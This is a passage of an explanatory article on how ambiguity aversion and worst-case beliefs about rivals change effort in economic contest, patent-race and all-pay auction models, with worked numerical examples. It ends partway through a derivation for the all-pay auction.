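# Ambiguity aversion and worst-case beliefs about rivals in contest and race models

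## What does it mean to judge a rival by its worst case?

In game theory, a contest is a game in which players spend resources to raise their chance of winning a prize, and losers do not get their spending back. A race is a contest over who reaches a goal first. Economists model patent races, election campaigns, lawsuits and wars this way. In the standard models, each player assigns probabilities to whatever it does not know about its rival. In a smaller literature, players do not know how strong the rival is, consider a range of probabilities possible, and judge each choice by its lowest expected payoff across that range. Economists call this attitude ambiguity aversion. The question is whether it makes players spend more or less.

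Two developers, A and B, are working on the same new technology. One will win a market worth $100 million and the other will get nothing. Each decides how much to spend without knowing whether the other is close to finishing or has barely begun. Game theorists call a player's hidden strength its "type", which may be its cost of effort, its value for the prize or its capability.

The contest success function turns both players' spending into chances of winning. *Contests with Ambiguity* (Kelsey and Melkonyan, 2018) uses a common general form, in which player *i* spends *x*ᵢ and wins with probability *h*(*x*ᵢ) divided by the sum of *h* over all players, where *h* rises with spending. Setting *h*(*x*) = *x* gives the lottery contest, where a player's chance of winning equals their share of total spending. If the prize is worth 100, A spends 30 and B spends 10, then A wins with probability 30/40,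 or 75 per cent, and A's expected payoff is 75 − 30 = 45.

### Risk and ambiguity

Suppose A learned that exactly half of all firms like B are strong. A would still not know whether B is strong, but it would know the odds, as with a fair coin toss. Economists call this risk. Usually nobody has such a figure, and A faces ambiguity, which is uncertainty that it cannot reduce to one probability distribution.

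The classic argument that the difference matters to behaviour comes from Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, which describes two urns of 100 balls each. Urn I holds red and black balls in an unknown proportion, and Urn II holds exactly 50 of each. You name a colour, draw a ball from one urn, and win $100 if the colour matches. Ellsberg reported that most people do not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but they would rather bet on Urn II than Urn I, whether the colour is red or black.

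No probability fits both preferences. Let *r* be the chance of drawing red from Urn I. Someone who prefers to bet on red from Urn II must think that *r* is below one half. The same person prefers to bet on black from Urn II, and so must think that 1 − *r* is below one half, which means that *r* is above one half. Ellsberg gathered these answers informally rather than in a controlled experiment, but later experiments have generally found the same aversion. He was impressed that reasonable people, including Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms of rational choice these preferences violate, kept to their choices after he pointed out the conflict.

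Such people may be comparing the lowest expected value of each bet, as Ellsberg's other urn illustrates. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A $100 bet on red has an expected value of $33, while a bet on black could be worth anything from $0 to $67. People tend to choose red. If yellow also wins in both bets, "black or yellow" has a known expected value of $67, while "red or yellow" could be worth anything from $33 to $100. People then tend to choose "black or yellow". This reversal breaks Savage's "sure-thing principle", by which a change that affects both bets equally should not reverse their order. Comparing the lowest expected values accounts for both choices, because red beats black by $33 to $0 and "black or yellow" beats "red or yellow" by $67 to $33.

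This rule ranks choices by their worst *expected value*, not their worst *outcome*. All four bets can end in a loss, so a person who looked only at worst outcomes would be indifferent among them. A developer who follows this rule can fear a strong rival without treating one as certain.

Ellsberg used "ambiguity" for a quality of information that depends on its amount, its reliability and how far its sources agree. A situation can be ambiguous even when there is plenty of information, if the evidence conflicts. The cases he expected people to find ambiguous include the results of research and development and "the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent", both of which Developer A faces.

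### The Bayesian player and the maxmin player

A Bayesian player holds one probability distribution over the rival's type and maximises expected payoff. If A puts probability *q* on a strong B, it values a choice *x* at

*q* · *u*(*x*, strong) + (1 − *q*) · *u*(*x*, weak),

where *u* is A's payoff, and it picks the *x* with the highest value.

The main alternative comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that Gilboa and Schmeidler published as a journal article in 1989. Their explanation of the urns is that a person with too little information to form one prior (a probability distribution held before any evidence comes in) considers a set of priors possible. The person values an option *f* at

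*V*(*f*) = min over *P* in *C* of E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)].

*C* is the set of priors, and E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)] is the expected utility of option *f* if the prior *P* is correct. A maxmin player finds each option's minimum expected utility over the priors in *C* and picks the option whose minimum is highest.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's preferences fit this formula exactly when they obey five axioms, most of them standard. The two most important are certainty independence and uncertainty aversion. *Certainty independence* requires that mixing two options with the same sure thing never changes their order, whereas Savage's theory and its relatives require this for mixing with *any* third option. *Uncertainty aversion* requires that someone who is indifferent between two options should find a random mixture of them at least as good as either. This is attractive because mixing can reduce ambiguity.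 Bets on red and on black from Urn I are both ambiguous, but someone who tosses a fair coin to choose the colour wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains.

The theorem determines the set *C* but does not explain where it comes from. Lo (1995), in *Equilibrium in Beliefs Under Uncertainty*, calls it convenient to read the set as the person's beliefs but offers no formal justification. A wide set may reflect poor information, great caution, or both.

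Developer A competes with B in a lottery contest for a prize of 100. A weak B spends 10 and a strong B spends 90. A can spend 10 or 30, or it can leave the contest and license its work to B, who would pay 12 if weak and 22 if strong. A thinks the probability that B is strong could be anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent. The table gives A's payoff from each option against each type of B, and then the value that three kinds of player would put on each option.

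| A's option | B weak | B strong | Bayesian, 40% strong | Bayesian, 60% strong | Maxmin, 20–60% strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend 10 | 40 | 0 | 24 | 16 | **16** |
| Spend 30 | 45 | −5 | **25** | 15 | 15 |
| License to B | 12 | 22 | 16 | **18** | 14 |

The Bayesian with a belief of 40 per cent, the middle of the range, spends 30. The more pessimistic Bayesian, with a belief of 60 per cent, licenses. The maxmin player spends 10.

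The entries in the last column rest on different probabilities that B is strong. A strong B is bad for A if A competes, so the maxmin player uses 60 per cent to value both levels of spending. A strong B is good for A if A licenses, so the player uses 20 per cent to value licensing. No single probability produces the whole column, and the same pattern appears in the urn example.

Without the licence, every remaining option is worse against a strong B, so the 60 per cent prior is the worst one for all of them, and the maxmin player behaves exactly like a Bayesian with that prior. The same equivalence holds in any contest where stronger types spend more and a player cannot profit from a rival's strength. It also makes maxmin players hard to identify. Lo points out that an observer who sees only one choice from a convex set of options can always explain it by some single probability. Here too,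 a Bayesian with a 55 per cent prior would spend 10, because that is worth 18 and each of the other two options is worth 17.5.

A maxmin player need not believe that the worst prior is true. Ellsberg described his cautious subject as conservative and not pessimistic, someone who acts *as though* the bad case were more likely than the best estimate suggests. His own rule was milder than maxmin. It took a weighted average of the best-estimate value and the worst value, with more weight on the estimate the more a person trusted it. Maxmin is the extreme case, with no weight on the best estimate, and critics object to it partly for that reason.

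### Equilibrium when types are ambiguous

So far we have taken B's spending as given, but in a game B also chooses, and B cannot see A. The standard approach, from the economist John Harsanyi, is to represent each player's hidden strength as a type, assume a common prior over types, and look for strategies that are best responses to each other. In *Incomplete Information Games with Multiple Priors*, Kajii and Ui (2004) keep this setup but give each player a set of priors, which may differ between players.

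A strategy in such a game is a plan that assigns an action to each type a player might be. Suppose that B plans to spend *x*(weak) if weak and *x*(strong) if strong. In equilibrium, A correctly anticipates this plan but does not know the probability of each type. For each spending level, A's worst-case expected payoff is the lowest expected payoff across all the distributions of B's type that A considers possible. Each type of A chooses the spending level that makes this payoff highest, and each type of B does the same about A. The plans form an equilibrium when no type of either player can raise its worst-case expected payoff by changing its action. Kajii and Ui prove that such an equilibrium exists whenever the numbers of types and actions are finite.

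This definition does not include the true distribution of types. That distribution determines how often strong and weak players meet, but each type responds only to its own worst case, which may be far from the truth. If 30 per cent of Bs were strong, A (without the licence) would still spend 10. It would earn 28 on average, compared with 30 if it spent 30. Two weak developers can likewise each plan for a strong rival without either making a mistake by its own standard.

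The two players' worst cases can contradict each other. Lo constructs a variant of the prisoner's dilemma in which each of two players chooses restraint or attack, and a hidden state determines which player would profit from attacking a restrained opponent. With payoffs that fit Lo's conditions, mutual restraint gives each player 5 and mutual attack gives each 2. A restrained player under attack gets 0. A lone attacker gets 10 in the state that favours it and 1 in the other. Both players regard any probability between 40 and 60 per cent as possible for the state that favours player 1. Player 1's worst case for attacking is 40 per cent, so it values attack at 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6. Player 2's worst case is 60 per cent, which also gives 4.6. Both prefer the 5 from mutual restraint, because each gives more weight to the state that favours the other. If they instead shared a single probability,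 their expected payoffs from attacking would add up to 11, so at least one of them would expect more than 5 and would attack.

One player's ambiguity also changes the behaviour of a player who has none. In a game that Kajii and Ui construct, player 2 chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one that pays 1 in normal conditions and loses 2 in a rare event. Player 1 wants only to match player 2's choice. Both initially assign the event the same small probability. Player 2 then receives a private signal whose link to the event is ambiguous, and afterwards regards every probability up to certainty as possible. Player 2 therefore chooses the safe action. Player 1 still assigns the event its original small probability but must choose the safe action too. A Bayesian developer that faces a maxmin rival is in the same position, since it must respond to what the rival does out of fear of the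 worst case.

Two technical choices matter in these models. The first is how a player revises a set of priors when it learns something, including its own type if the two players' strengths are related. It can update every prior by Bayes's rule or keep only the priors that made the observation most likely, and Kajii and Ui give a game in which an equilibrium under one method fails under the other. The second is whether players may randomise. Maxmin players like to hedge, so a coin toss can be worth more to them than any definite action. For example, developer A would get 17.6 against either type of B by licensing with probability 0.8 and spending 10 otherwise, while its best definite action is worth 16. Kajii and Ui therefore define one equilibrium that allows randomising and another in which every player picks a definite action. The choice mostly doesn't matter in a plain contest, because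 the same type of rival is worst at every level of spending and randomising provides no hedge.

Models also differ in how much a player knows about the rival's type. The players in Nehama (2016), in *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types Using the MINthenMAX Decision Model*, know which types are possible but not how likely each one is. They compare worst outcomes, as if they considered every distribution over the possible types. This can be too blunt to predict much. In a game where two people, each with four possible preferences, try to meet at one of four places, Nehama's bound implies that more than 96 per cent of all definite plans count as equilibria, because a failure to meet is the worst outcome of almost every choice. Nehama therefore breaks ties by the best outcome. Ties are less of a problem in contests, since each level of spending usually has its own worst-case payoff. Hanany,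 Klibanoff and Mukerji (2016), in *Incomplete Information Games with Ambiguity Averse Players*, also put the ambiguity on types but replace the minimum with a smoother form of aversion. Azrieli and Teper (2011), in *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium existence in games with incomplete information*, show that, given continuous and monotone preferences, an equilibrium exists in every such game if and only if all the players are averse to uncertainty.

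In Lo's main definition, a player has a set of priors over the rival's *actions* rather than types, and equilibrium requires that every action the player thinks possible be a best response for the rival. Kelsey and Melkonyan also assume doubt about what rivals will do. Doubt about types and doubt about actions are related, as *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (Ui 2023) makes clear by separating ambiguity about the state of the world from ambiguity about other players' actions. If a weak B spends 10 and a strong B spends 90, and A can't assign probabilities to B's type, then A can't assign them to B's spending either. But B's plan limits what A can fear when the doubt starts from types, whereas the modeller has to set the limits some other way when it starts from actions.

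### Three measures of racing intensity

"Racing harder" can mean spending more effort, as when A spends 30 instead of 10. It can also mean moving earlier, as when A commits to a design or launches a product sooner than it would have liked so that B does not get there first, which economists call preemption. Or it can mean investing less in safety, as when A cuts its testing to finish sooner. Racing intensity covers all three, and they need not change together. A developer that thinks it is far behind might cut both its budget and its testing, and so race less hard as measured by effort but harder as measured by safety.

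The comparison throughout is between a maxmin player and a Bayesian whose single prior lies in the maxmin player's set. The maxmin player never values an option more highly than the Bayesian does, because a minimum over a set cannot exceed the value at any member of it. But a player who expects less from a contest may still spend more on it. In the table, without the licence, the Bayesian at 40 per cent spent 30 and the maxmin player spent 10. If B instead spends 3 when weak and 30 when strong, and nothing else changes, the Bayesian values spending 10 at 46.2 and spending 30 at 44.5, so it spends 10. The maxmin player values them at 35.8 and 36.4, so it spends 30.

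## When does a stronger imagined rival make a player try harder?

Fear of a strong B made developer A spend less than a Bayesian would when a strong B spent 90, and more when a strong B spent 30. The player chooses its best response to the worst-case rival, meaning the effort that is best given what it believes that rival does. Fear of a strong rival therefore raises effort only where the best response to that rival is higher than the best response to weaker ones.

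### The best response in a lottery contest

Suppose that A competes for a prize *V* against a rival who spends *y*. A's payoff from spending *x* is

*u*(*x*, *y*) = *V* · *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*.

A higher *y* lowers this payoff at every positive *x*, so the worst rival is always the one who spends the most. A maxmin player who knows nothing about the odds of meeting each rival acts as if it will certainly meet that rival.

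One more unit of spending raises A's chance of winning by *y*/(*x* + *y*)², which is worth *Vy*/(*x* + *y*)² and costs 1. A should keep adding units until the two are equal, which happens when (*x* + *y*)² = *Vy*. The best response is therefore

*x* = √(*Vy*) − *y*.

This rises with *y* until *y* = *V*/4, where A also spends *V*/4, and then falls. Once the rival spends the full value of the prize, A's best response is to spend nothing. With a prize of 100:

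| Rival spends | A's best effort | A's chance of winning | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 21 | 70% | 49 |
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 64 | 16 | 20% | 4 |

An extra unit of spending helps A most when the two sides are level. Against a rival who spends 9, A can win most of the time by spending little, and spending more adds little to an already high chance. Each extra unit also raises A's chance only slightly against a rival who spends 64.

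The value of A's next unit changes with the rival's spending at the rate *V*(*x* − *y*)/(*x* + *y*)³, which is positive when A is ahead and negative when A is behind. Kelsey and Melkonyan write that a player who is ahead will "keep up" with a rival who spends more, while one who is behind will partly "give in". Economists call the second reaction the discouragement effect, in which a player cuts its effort when it believes it is far behind. If there are several rivals, A responds to the sum of their spending. If three rivals spend 12 each, A is past the peak, even though its best response of 24 is twice what each of them spends.

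### Maxmin and Bayesian effort

Now suppose that the rival will spend either 9 or 25. A Bayesian who thinks the two equally likely sets the average value of an extra unit equal to its cost:

½ · 900/(*x* + 9)² + ½ · 2500/(*x* + 25)² = 1.

The Bayesian player spends about 22.6. A maxmin player who has no idea of the odds prepares for a rival who spends 25, and spends 25 in response. If the rival will spend either 9 or 64, the same calculation has the Bayesian spending about 19.8, while the maxmin player spends 16.

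| Rival spends | Bayesian, even odds | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or 25 | 22.6 | 25 |
| 9 or 64 | 19.8 | 16 |
| 1 or 64 | 10.0 | 16 |

The last row may be surprising, since a rival who spends 64 is far past the peak. But a rival who spends 1 is so weak that A needs only 9 to beat it most of the time, and 16 is more than 9. The comparison that matters is between the best responses to the two possible rivals. If they spend *y*₁ and *y*₂, with *y*₂ the larger, the response to the stronger rival exceeds the response to the weaker one by

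(√*y*₂ − √*y*₁) · (√*V* − √*y*₁ − √*y*₂).

With a prize of 100, the maxmin player tries harder than the Bayesian when the square roots of the rival's two possible efforts add up to less than 10. The maxmin player tries harder when those efforts are 9 and 25 (the roots add up to 8) or 1 and 64 (9), but less hard when they are 9 and 64 (11). The Bayesian's odds don't affect the direction, because any Bayesian who gives both efforts positive probability chooses an effort between the best responses to them.

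Ambiguity can move effort in the opposite direction from ordinary risk. If A knows that the rival will spend exactly 17, the average of 9 and 25, A spends 24.2. If the rival is equally likely to spend 9 or 25, A spends only 22.6. If A doesn't know the odds and is a maxmin player, A spends 25, because it plans for the worst case instead of averaging over the two.

If the odds really are even, these differences in effort barely reduce the maxmin player's expected payoff. The player loses about 0.1 out of 36.9 in the first row of the table and about 0.4 out of 26.4 in the second. Payoffs in a lottery contest are nearly flat around the best choice, so a belief can change effort a lot while hardly lowering the player's payoff.

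### A patent race with the cost paid up front

In a patent race, a player does not know when anyone will finish. The classic models represent a rival's strength by its success rate, the probability per year that it makes the discovery. A rival with a rate of 0.1 takes ten years on average, and one with a rate of 0.4 takes two and a half.

In Loury (1979), *Market Structure and Innovation*, each firm pays a lump sum *x* at the start, which buys it a success rate *h*. The first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. Let *a* be the rival's rate and *r* the interest rate. The race is still open after *t* years with probability e^(−(*a* + *h*)*t*), the firm then succeeds at rate *h*, and discounting shrinks the prize by e^(−*rt*). Adding up over all dates gives the expected payoff

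*V* · *h*/(*a* + *r* + *h*) − *x*.

This is almost the lottery contest, with the firm's rate in place of its effort and *a* + *r* in place of the rival's effort. Discounting works like an extra competitor, since a slow firm loses value even if nobody beats it. The firm's best response is therefore hump-shaped again. Under Loury's condition, a firm responds to a faster rival by spending more while its own rate *h* is above *a* + *r*, and less once *h* is below it.

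Suppose the prize is worth $100 million, the interest rate *r* is 10 per cent, and a success rate of *h* costs $50*h*² million. Returns diminish, since a rate of 0.4 costs $8 million and a rate of 0.8 costs $32 million. The firm's best rate satisfies *h*(*s* + *h*)² = *s*, where *s* is the rival's rate *a* plus *r*. The firm spends $10.6 million against a rival with a rate of 0.1, a maximum of $12.5 million against a rate of 0.4, and $8 million against a rate of 1.5.

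Two identical firms in this race are just past the peak, because each firm's rate equals its rival's and is therefore below the rival's rate plus the interest rate. Fear of a faster rival therefore lowers spending when the firms are identical. Loury also found that each firm invests less as more firms enter.

### A patent race with a running cost

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed one assumption. Their firms pay *x* every year until somebody makes the discovery, and then stop paying. The expected discounted cost becomes *x*/(*a* + *r* + *h*), so the payoff is

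(*Vh* − *x*)/(*a* + *r* + *h*).

Some of Loury's conclusions reverse. A firm's spending always rises with its rival's success rate, and each firm spends more as more firms enter.

Let *W* be the value of being in the race, which is the payoff above at its best. If the firm makes the discovery, it gains the prize but gives up its place in the race, so its net gain is *V* − *W*. In the numerical example, raising the success rate by a small amount costs 100*h* per unit a year and brings a gain of 100 − *W* per unit. The best rate is therefore

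*h* = 1 − *W*/100.

A faster rival lowers *W*, so the firm has less to lose by ending the race and tries harder to end it, which raises *h*. Solving for *h* gives √(*s*² + 2*s*) − *s*, which rises toward 1 as *s* increases but never reaches it. The table shows spending in millions of dollars, with the same prize, interest rate and technology in both races. The Bayesian considers the two possible rivals equally likely.

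| Rival's success rate | Lump sum, in total | Running cost, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.6 | 10.7 |
| 0.4 | 12.5 | 19.1 |
| 1.5 | 8.0 | 32.0 |
| 0.1 or 0.4: Bayesian | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| 0.1 or 0.4: maxmin | 12.5 | 19.1 |
| 0.1 or 1.5: Bayesian | 9.6 | 15.6 |
| 0.1 or 1.5: maxmin | 8.0 | 32.0 |

With a running cost, the maxmin firm does more research than the Bayesian firm in both comparisons, and in the second it spends twice as much per year. With a lump-sum cost, it spends more in one comparison and less in the other. The results differ because a strong rival can reduce a running cost but not a lump sum. A firm that has already paid for its laboratory loses the money if the rival succeeds the next day, while a firm that pays salaries monthly stops paying when the rival succeeds. With a running cost, a fast rival therefore lowers the total the firm expects to spend as well as its chance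 of winning the prize.

Faster research also doesn't always cost more in total. Against the rival with a rate of 0.1, the race lasts 1.8 years on average and the firm spends about $19 million. Against the rival with a rate of 1.5, the firm spends three times as much per year, but the race lasts only five months on average, so the total is about $14 million.

Lee and Wilde also allow a fixed fee for entering the race, which brings discouragement back. In the example, being in the race is worth $54 million against the slowest rival and $20 million against the fastest. If entry costs $30 million, a maxmin firm that fears the fastest rival stays out, while the Bayesian firm values the race at about $36 million and enters. Worst-case beliefs therefore make a firm research faster if it enters, but can keep it from entering. Most real projects have both fixed costs, such as a laboratory, and ongoing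 costs, such as salaries, and the balance between them decides which effect is larger.

The Bayesian figures assume that the firm chooses its success rate once and keeps to it. But a firm unsure of its rival's speed would learn from each month the rival fails to win, and could slow down as a fast rival came to look less likely.

### When losing pays

In both of these races the loser gets nothing. *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (Doraszelski, 2008) adds a payoff for the loser, who may be able to imitate the winner's discovery. Firms pay a running cost, as in Lee and Wilde's race. If the payoff from imitating is below *W*, the value of staying in the race, a firm still speeds up when its rival does. If the payoff is above *W*, the firm slows down, because it would rather let the rival finish the work. When imitation is free and immediate, each firm in Doraszelski's example does research at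 a rate of 0.073, compared with 0.167 when the winner takes everything.

Even when its best response slopes downwards, a maxmin firm does more research than a Bayesian, because the worst rival is now the slow one. Suppose that the loser receives $80 million in the example above. Being in the race is worth $77 million against a rival with a rate of 1.5, since the firm can expect to be imitating it within months, but only $67 million against a rival with a rate of 0.1. The maxmin firm therefore plans for the slow rival and spends $5.4 million a year. It would spend $2.7 million if it expected the fast one, and a Bayesian would spend something in between. The rule *h* = 1 − *W*/100 holds with or without imitation, so the rival that makes the race least valuable always leads to the fastest research.

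### Falling behind

These races leave out one common reason for discouragement, because a rival can be faster but never already ahead. Success rates depend only on current spending, so a firm's past research has no bearing on what it does now, as Doraszelski (2003) points out.

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg and colleagues model a race in which a firm's chances depend on the research it has already done. A follower that cannot jump ahead of the leader has no reason to compete, so even a tiny lead can be enough to drive it out. If firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay, the follower may overtake the leader unnoticed, and competition survives. A maxmin firm that cannot rule out being slightly behind, and cannot jump ahead, has reason to quit a race it may be leading.

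### Strength as skill

So far, a strong rival has been one that spends more or discovers faster. A rival can also be strong in that it would usually win if both sides tried equally hard. Giebe and Gürtler (2024), in *Player strength and effort in contests*, model this with a tournament in which each player's output is its effort plus a random amount of skill. A stronger player draws its skill from a better distribution. Players know the distributions but not the draws.

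With two players and one prize, both exert the same effort however unequal they are, because extra effort matters only when their outputs are almost tied, and a near-tie is equally likely from either side's point of view. Their shared effort falls as the gap in average skill widens. Suppose that the prize is 100, effort *e* costs *e*²/2, and the difference in skill follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. Two players of equal average skill each exert an effort of 4.0. If one is better by 10 on average, both exert 2.4, and if one is better by 20, both exert 0.5.

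With three or more players, the result depends on how the contest awards its prizes. Giebe and Gürtler prove that stronger players exert more effort than weaker ones when only the best performer wins, and less when everyone except the worst performer receives the same prize. Extra effort is most likely to change who gets a prize near the cutoff between winners and losers, and weak players are closer to a cutoff at the bottom. Giebe and Gürtler compare different players in one contest, not different beliefs held by one player, but their result suggests that a firm that imagines strong rivals has more reason to work hard if it only has to avoid coming last than if only first place wins a prize.

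### Contests where a leader strengthens its rival

The hump in the lottery contest comes from the formula for winning. In *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, Sorokin and Matros (2026) show that in every contest in Tullock's family, where a player wins with probability *xʳ*/(*xʳ* + *yʳ*), the trailing player's next unit of effort becomes less effective when the leading player spends more. They call this effect suppression and the opposite effect empowerment.

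Their patent example shows how each could arise. If patents are strong, further research by the leading firm gives it more exclusive control over the field, which makes the follower's research worth less. If patents are weak, the leader's knowledge spreads through imitation, reverse engineering and staff who change jobs, which makes the follower's research worth more.

Sorokin and Matros study both cases with a cubic formula for the probability of winning:

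*P*(*x*, *y*) = ½ + (*x* − *y*)(*c* − *b*(*x* + *y*) + *kxy*).

The parameter *c* sets the return to the first units of effort, *b* sets how fast returns decline, and *k* (called *a* in the paper) sets the interaction between the players. The rival's effort changes the value of the player's next unit of effort at the rate 2*k*(*x* − *y*). If *k* is positive, the player's best response rises with the rival's effort while the player is ahead and falls once the player is behind, as in the lottery contest. If *k* is negative, the pattern reverses, and the best-response curve has a valley instead of a hump.

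With *c* = 1, *b* = ½, *k* = −1, a prize of 1 and a cost of ½ per unit of effort, the best response to a rival effort of *y* is (½ + *y*²)/(1 + 2*y*). It equals 0.425 against a rival effort of 0.1, 0.367 against 0.4 and 0.391 against 0.6. If the rival's effort is 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability, a Bayesian chooses 0.38 and a maxmin player chooses 0.391. If it is 0.1 or 0.4 with equal probability, the Bayesian chooses 0.39 and the maxmin player chooses 0.367. In the lottery contest, fear of a strong rival reduces the effort of a player who expects to trail and increases the effort of one who expects to lead. Under empowerment, the same fear increases the effort of a player who expects to trail and reduces the effort of one who expects to lead.

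The cubic formula gives sensible probabilities only when the two efforts are fairly close. When they are far apart, extra effort can lower a player's chance of winning. Sorokin and Matros present the formula as a simple benchmark, much like the straight-line demand curves economists use.

They also find that when Bayesian players know the distribution of each other's costs and every type stays in the contest, a wider spread of costs around the same average lowers expected effort under suppression and raises it under empowerment. This result does not carry over to ambiguity. In the lottery contest, which is suppressive, a known coin toss between 9 and 25 lowered effort, but a maxmin player who faced the same two possible rivals without knowing the odds raised it.

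### When racing risks everything

A stronger rival also encourages effort when racing endangers the player's own future profits. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that each advance a technology until they choose to stop. Competition between AI developers motivates the model. Each advance of the frontier risks a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's.

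The key assumption is that when a firm takes another step, its profits grow by at least as large a percentage against a more advanced rival as against a less advanced one. This holds, for example, if the firms split a fixed market in proportion to e raised to the power of their technology levels. While the leader keeps developing, its profits then grow at a yearly rate equal to its rival's market share. If development carries a disaster risk of 20 per cent a year, a leader whose rival has stopped with 40 per cent of the market continues, because it gains more than it risks. If the rival has stopped with 10 per cent, the leader stops too.

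A maxmin leader's worst case is the most advanced rival it thinks possible, so it would keep racing for at least as long as a Bayesian would. There is no discouragement effect because racing makes the leader give up a share of what it already has, and a strong rival has already reduced the amount it has.

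## What happens when both sides assume the worst?

The calculations so far held the rival's effort fixed. Now suppose that A and B are each unsure how strong the other is, and each plans for the strongest rival it thinks possible. Each player's caution then changes what the other should do. In a lottery contest, strong players try a little harder and weak players ease off. Total effort can rise or fall, and the caution on both sides does not keep pushing it higher.

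### Strong and weak players in a lottery contest

A worked example, not a published result, shows how this happens. It applies the equilibrium that Kajii and Ui defined to the lottery contest. Each player is either strong, with a cost of 1 per unit of effort, or weak, with a cost of *k* per unit, where *k* lies between 1 and 4. Effort is therefore no longer the same thing as spending, because a weak developer pays more for the same research. A player with cost *c* who exerts effort *x* against a rival's effort *y* expects

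*V* · *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *c* · *x*.

Each player knows its own cost and that the rival's cost is either 1 or *k*, but not the odds, so its set of priors contains every probability of a strong rival from 0 to 1. Strong players exert more effort than weak ones in equilibrium, so a strong rival is the worst case, and both types choose their effort as if they were certain to face one.

A strong player thus plans for a rival exactly like itself. Two equal players with a cost of 1 each exert *V*/4, as the last section's best-response formula implies. A weak player plans for a rival who exerts *V*/4. It adds effort until the value of one more unit equals its cost of *k*, which gives (*x* + *V*/4)² = *V*²/(4*k*), and so

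*x* = *V*/(2√*k*) − *V*/4.

With a prize of 100 and *k* = 2.25, a strong player exerts 25 and a weak one 8.3.

Bayesian players take both types of rival into account. Let *p* be the true share of strong players, which Bayesians know, and let *s* and *w* be the efforts of strong and weak types. Each type sets the average value of one more unit equal to its cost:

*p* · *V*/(4*s*) + (1 − *p*) · *Vw*/(*s* + *w*)² = 1 for the strong type,

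*p* · *Vs*/(*s* + *w*)² + (1 − *p*) · *V*/(4*w*) = *k* for the weak type.

If half of all players are strong, the solution is *s* = 23.2 and *w* = 10.3. Ambiguity therefore raises the strong type's effort by 1.8 and lowers the weak type's by 2.0.

The two types move in opposite directions because a strong player's worst rival is another strong player, against whom its effort peaks. A weak player would exert 11.1 against another weak player, but its worst rival is far ahead of it, so the discouragement effect reduces its effort.

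This also explains why there is no spiral. Suppose one player switches from Bayesian to maxmin while everyone else stays Bayesian. A strong player would raise its effort from 23.2 to just under 25, and a weak player would cut its effort from 10.3 to 8.9. When everyone else switches too, the strong player's effort hardly changes further, and the weak player's falls a little more, to 8.3, because the strong rival it fears now exerts 25 instead of 23.2. If strong players went above 25, each would do best to cut back.

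Ambiguity widens the gap between the types, but its effect on average effort depends on their mix. The two types of maxmin player exert efforts of 25 and 8.3 whatever the true mix.

| Share of strong players | Bayesian, strong | Bayesian, weak | Average effort, Bayesian | Average effort, maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22.4 | 11.0 | 12.1 | 10.0 |
| 50% | 23.2 | 10.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 90% | 24.5 | 9.0 | 22.9 | 23.3 |

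Average effort falls by about a sixth where strong players are rare, barely changes where they are half the population, and rises by about 2 per cent where they are common. The two kinds of player reach the same average when slightly more than half are strong. The fall is larger than the rise because strong players are already near their maximum effort, while in a mostly weak field nearly everyone holds back for fear of a strong opponent few of them will meet.

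With equal numbers of each type, average effort stays at 16.7, but its average cost falls from 23.2 to 21.9 because weak players, whose effort costs more, cut back. A strong player's expected payoff rises from 36.5 to 37.5, since weak rivals compete less hard, and a weak player's rises from 17.2 to 18.8. The weak player does worse against strong rivals but better against other weak ones, because both now save effort that mostly cancelled out. A strong player now beats a weak one 75 per cent of the time instead of 69.

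Complete ignorance is an extreme assumption. A player who thinks the share of strong rivals is between 10 and 90 per cent acts like a Bayesian who thinks it is 90 per cent. Whatever the true share, the player's effort is 24.5 if strong and 9.0 if weak (last row of the table). The gap in effort between strong and weak players is wider than when Bayesians think the two types are equally likely, but narrower than under complete ignorance.

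At the other extreme, a weak maxmin player drops out if *k* reaches 4, where the formula for the weak type's effort gives zero. With equal numbers of each type, a weak Bayesian would still exert an effort of 5.1, because the rival might also be weak. If two weak maxmin players met, both would stay out, even though either could have won the prize with a token effort.

### The all-pay auction

In a lottery contest, a player who tries less may still win, whereas in an all-pay auction the highest effort always wins and everyone pays. In a war of attrition, the player who holds out longest wins, and costs mount for both sides until one quits. In *Ambiguity aversion in the all‐pay auction and war of attrition*, Stong (2018) analysed the last two games with maxmin players.

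Economists have used the all-pay auction to model lawsuits, research contests and competition for university places. They have used the war of attrition to model strikes, fights over industry standards and firms waiting for each other to leave a crowded market. Stong argues that players in such contests often cannot learn how much their rivals want to win, because they rarely compete or because something new has just changed the industry. Stong's fullest example is lobbying over American state pensions. Estimates of the states' combined unfunded obligations in 2012 ranged from $730 billion to $4.4 trillion. The lobbies also had to guess voters' mood and how far the law would let a state change its pension system, so they had little basis for a single probability distribution over how hard their opponents would fight.

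In Stong's model, a player's type is the value it places on the prize, and a strong player has a high value. Each player knows its own value, considers a set of possible distributions for its rival's value, and chooses its effort, or bid, by the maxmin rule.

To find the equilibrium of the all-pay auction, suppose that higher types bid more, according to some plan *b*(*v*). A player who bids as much as type *t* would then beats every rival whose value is below *t*. The payoff is the prize minus the bid after a win and just the loss of the bid after a defeat, so the worst prior is the one that makes winning least likely. Let *G*(*t*) be the lowest probability, across the set of priors, that the rival's value is below *t*. A player with value *v* then expects, at worst,

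*v* · *G*(*t*) − *b*(*t*).

Raising the bid to that of a slightly higher type gains *v* · *g*(*t*), where *g* is the rate at which *G* rises, and costs *b*′(*t*). In equilibrium a player with value *v* has no reason to imitate anyone else, so *b*′(*v*) = *v* · *g*(*v*). Adding this up from the lowest type gives

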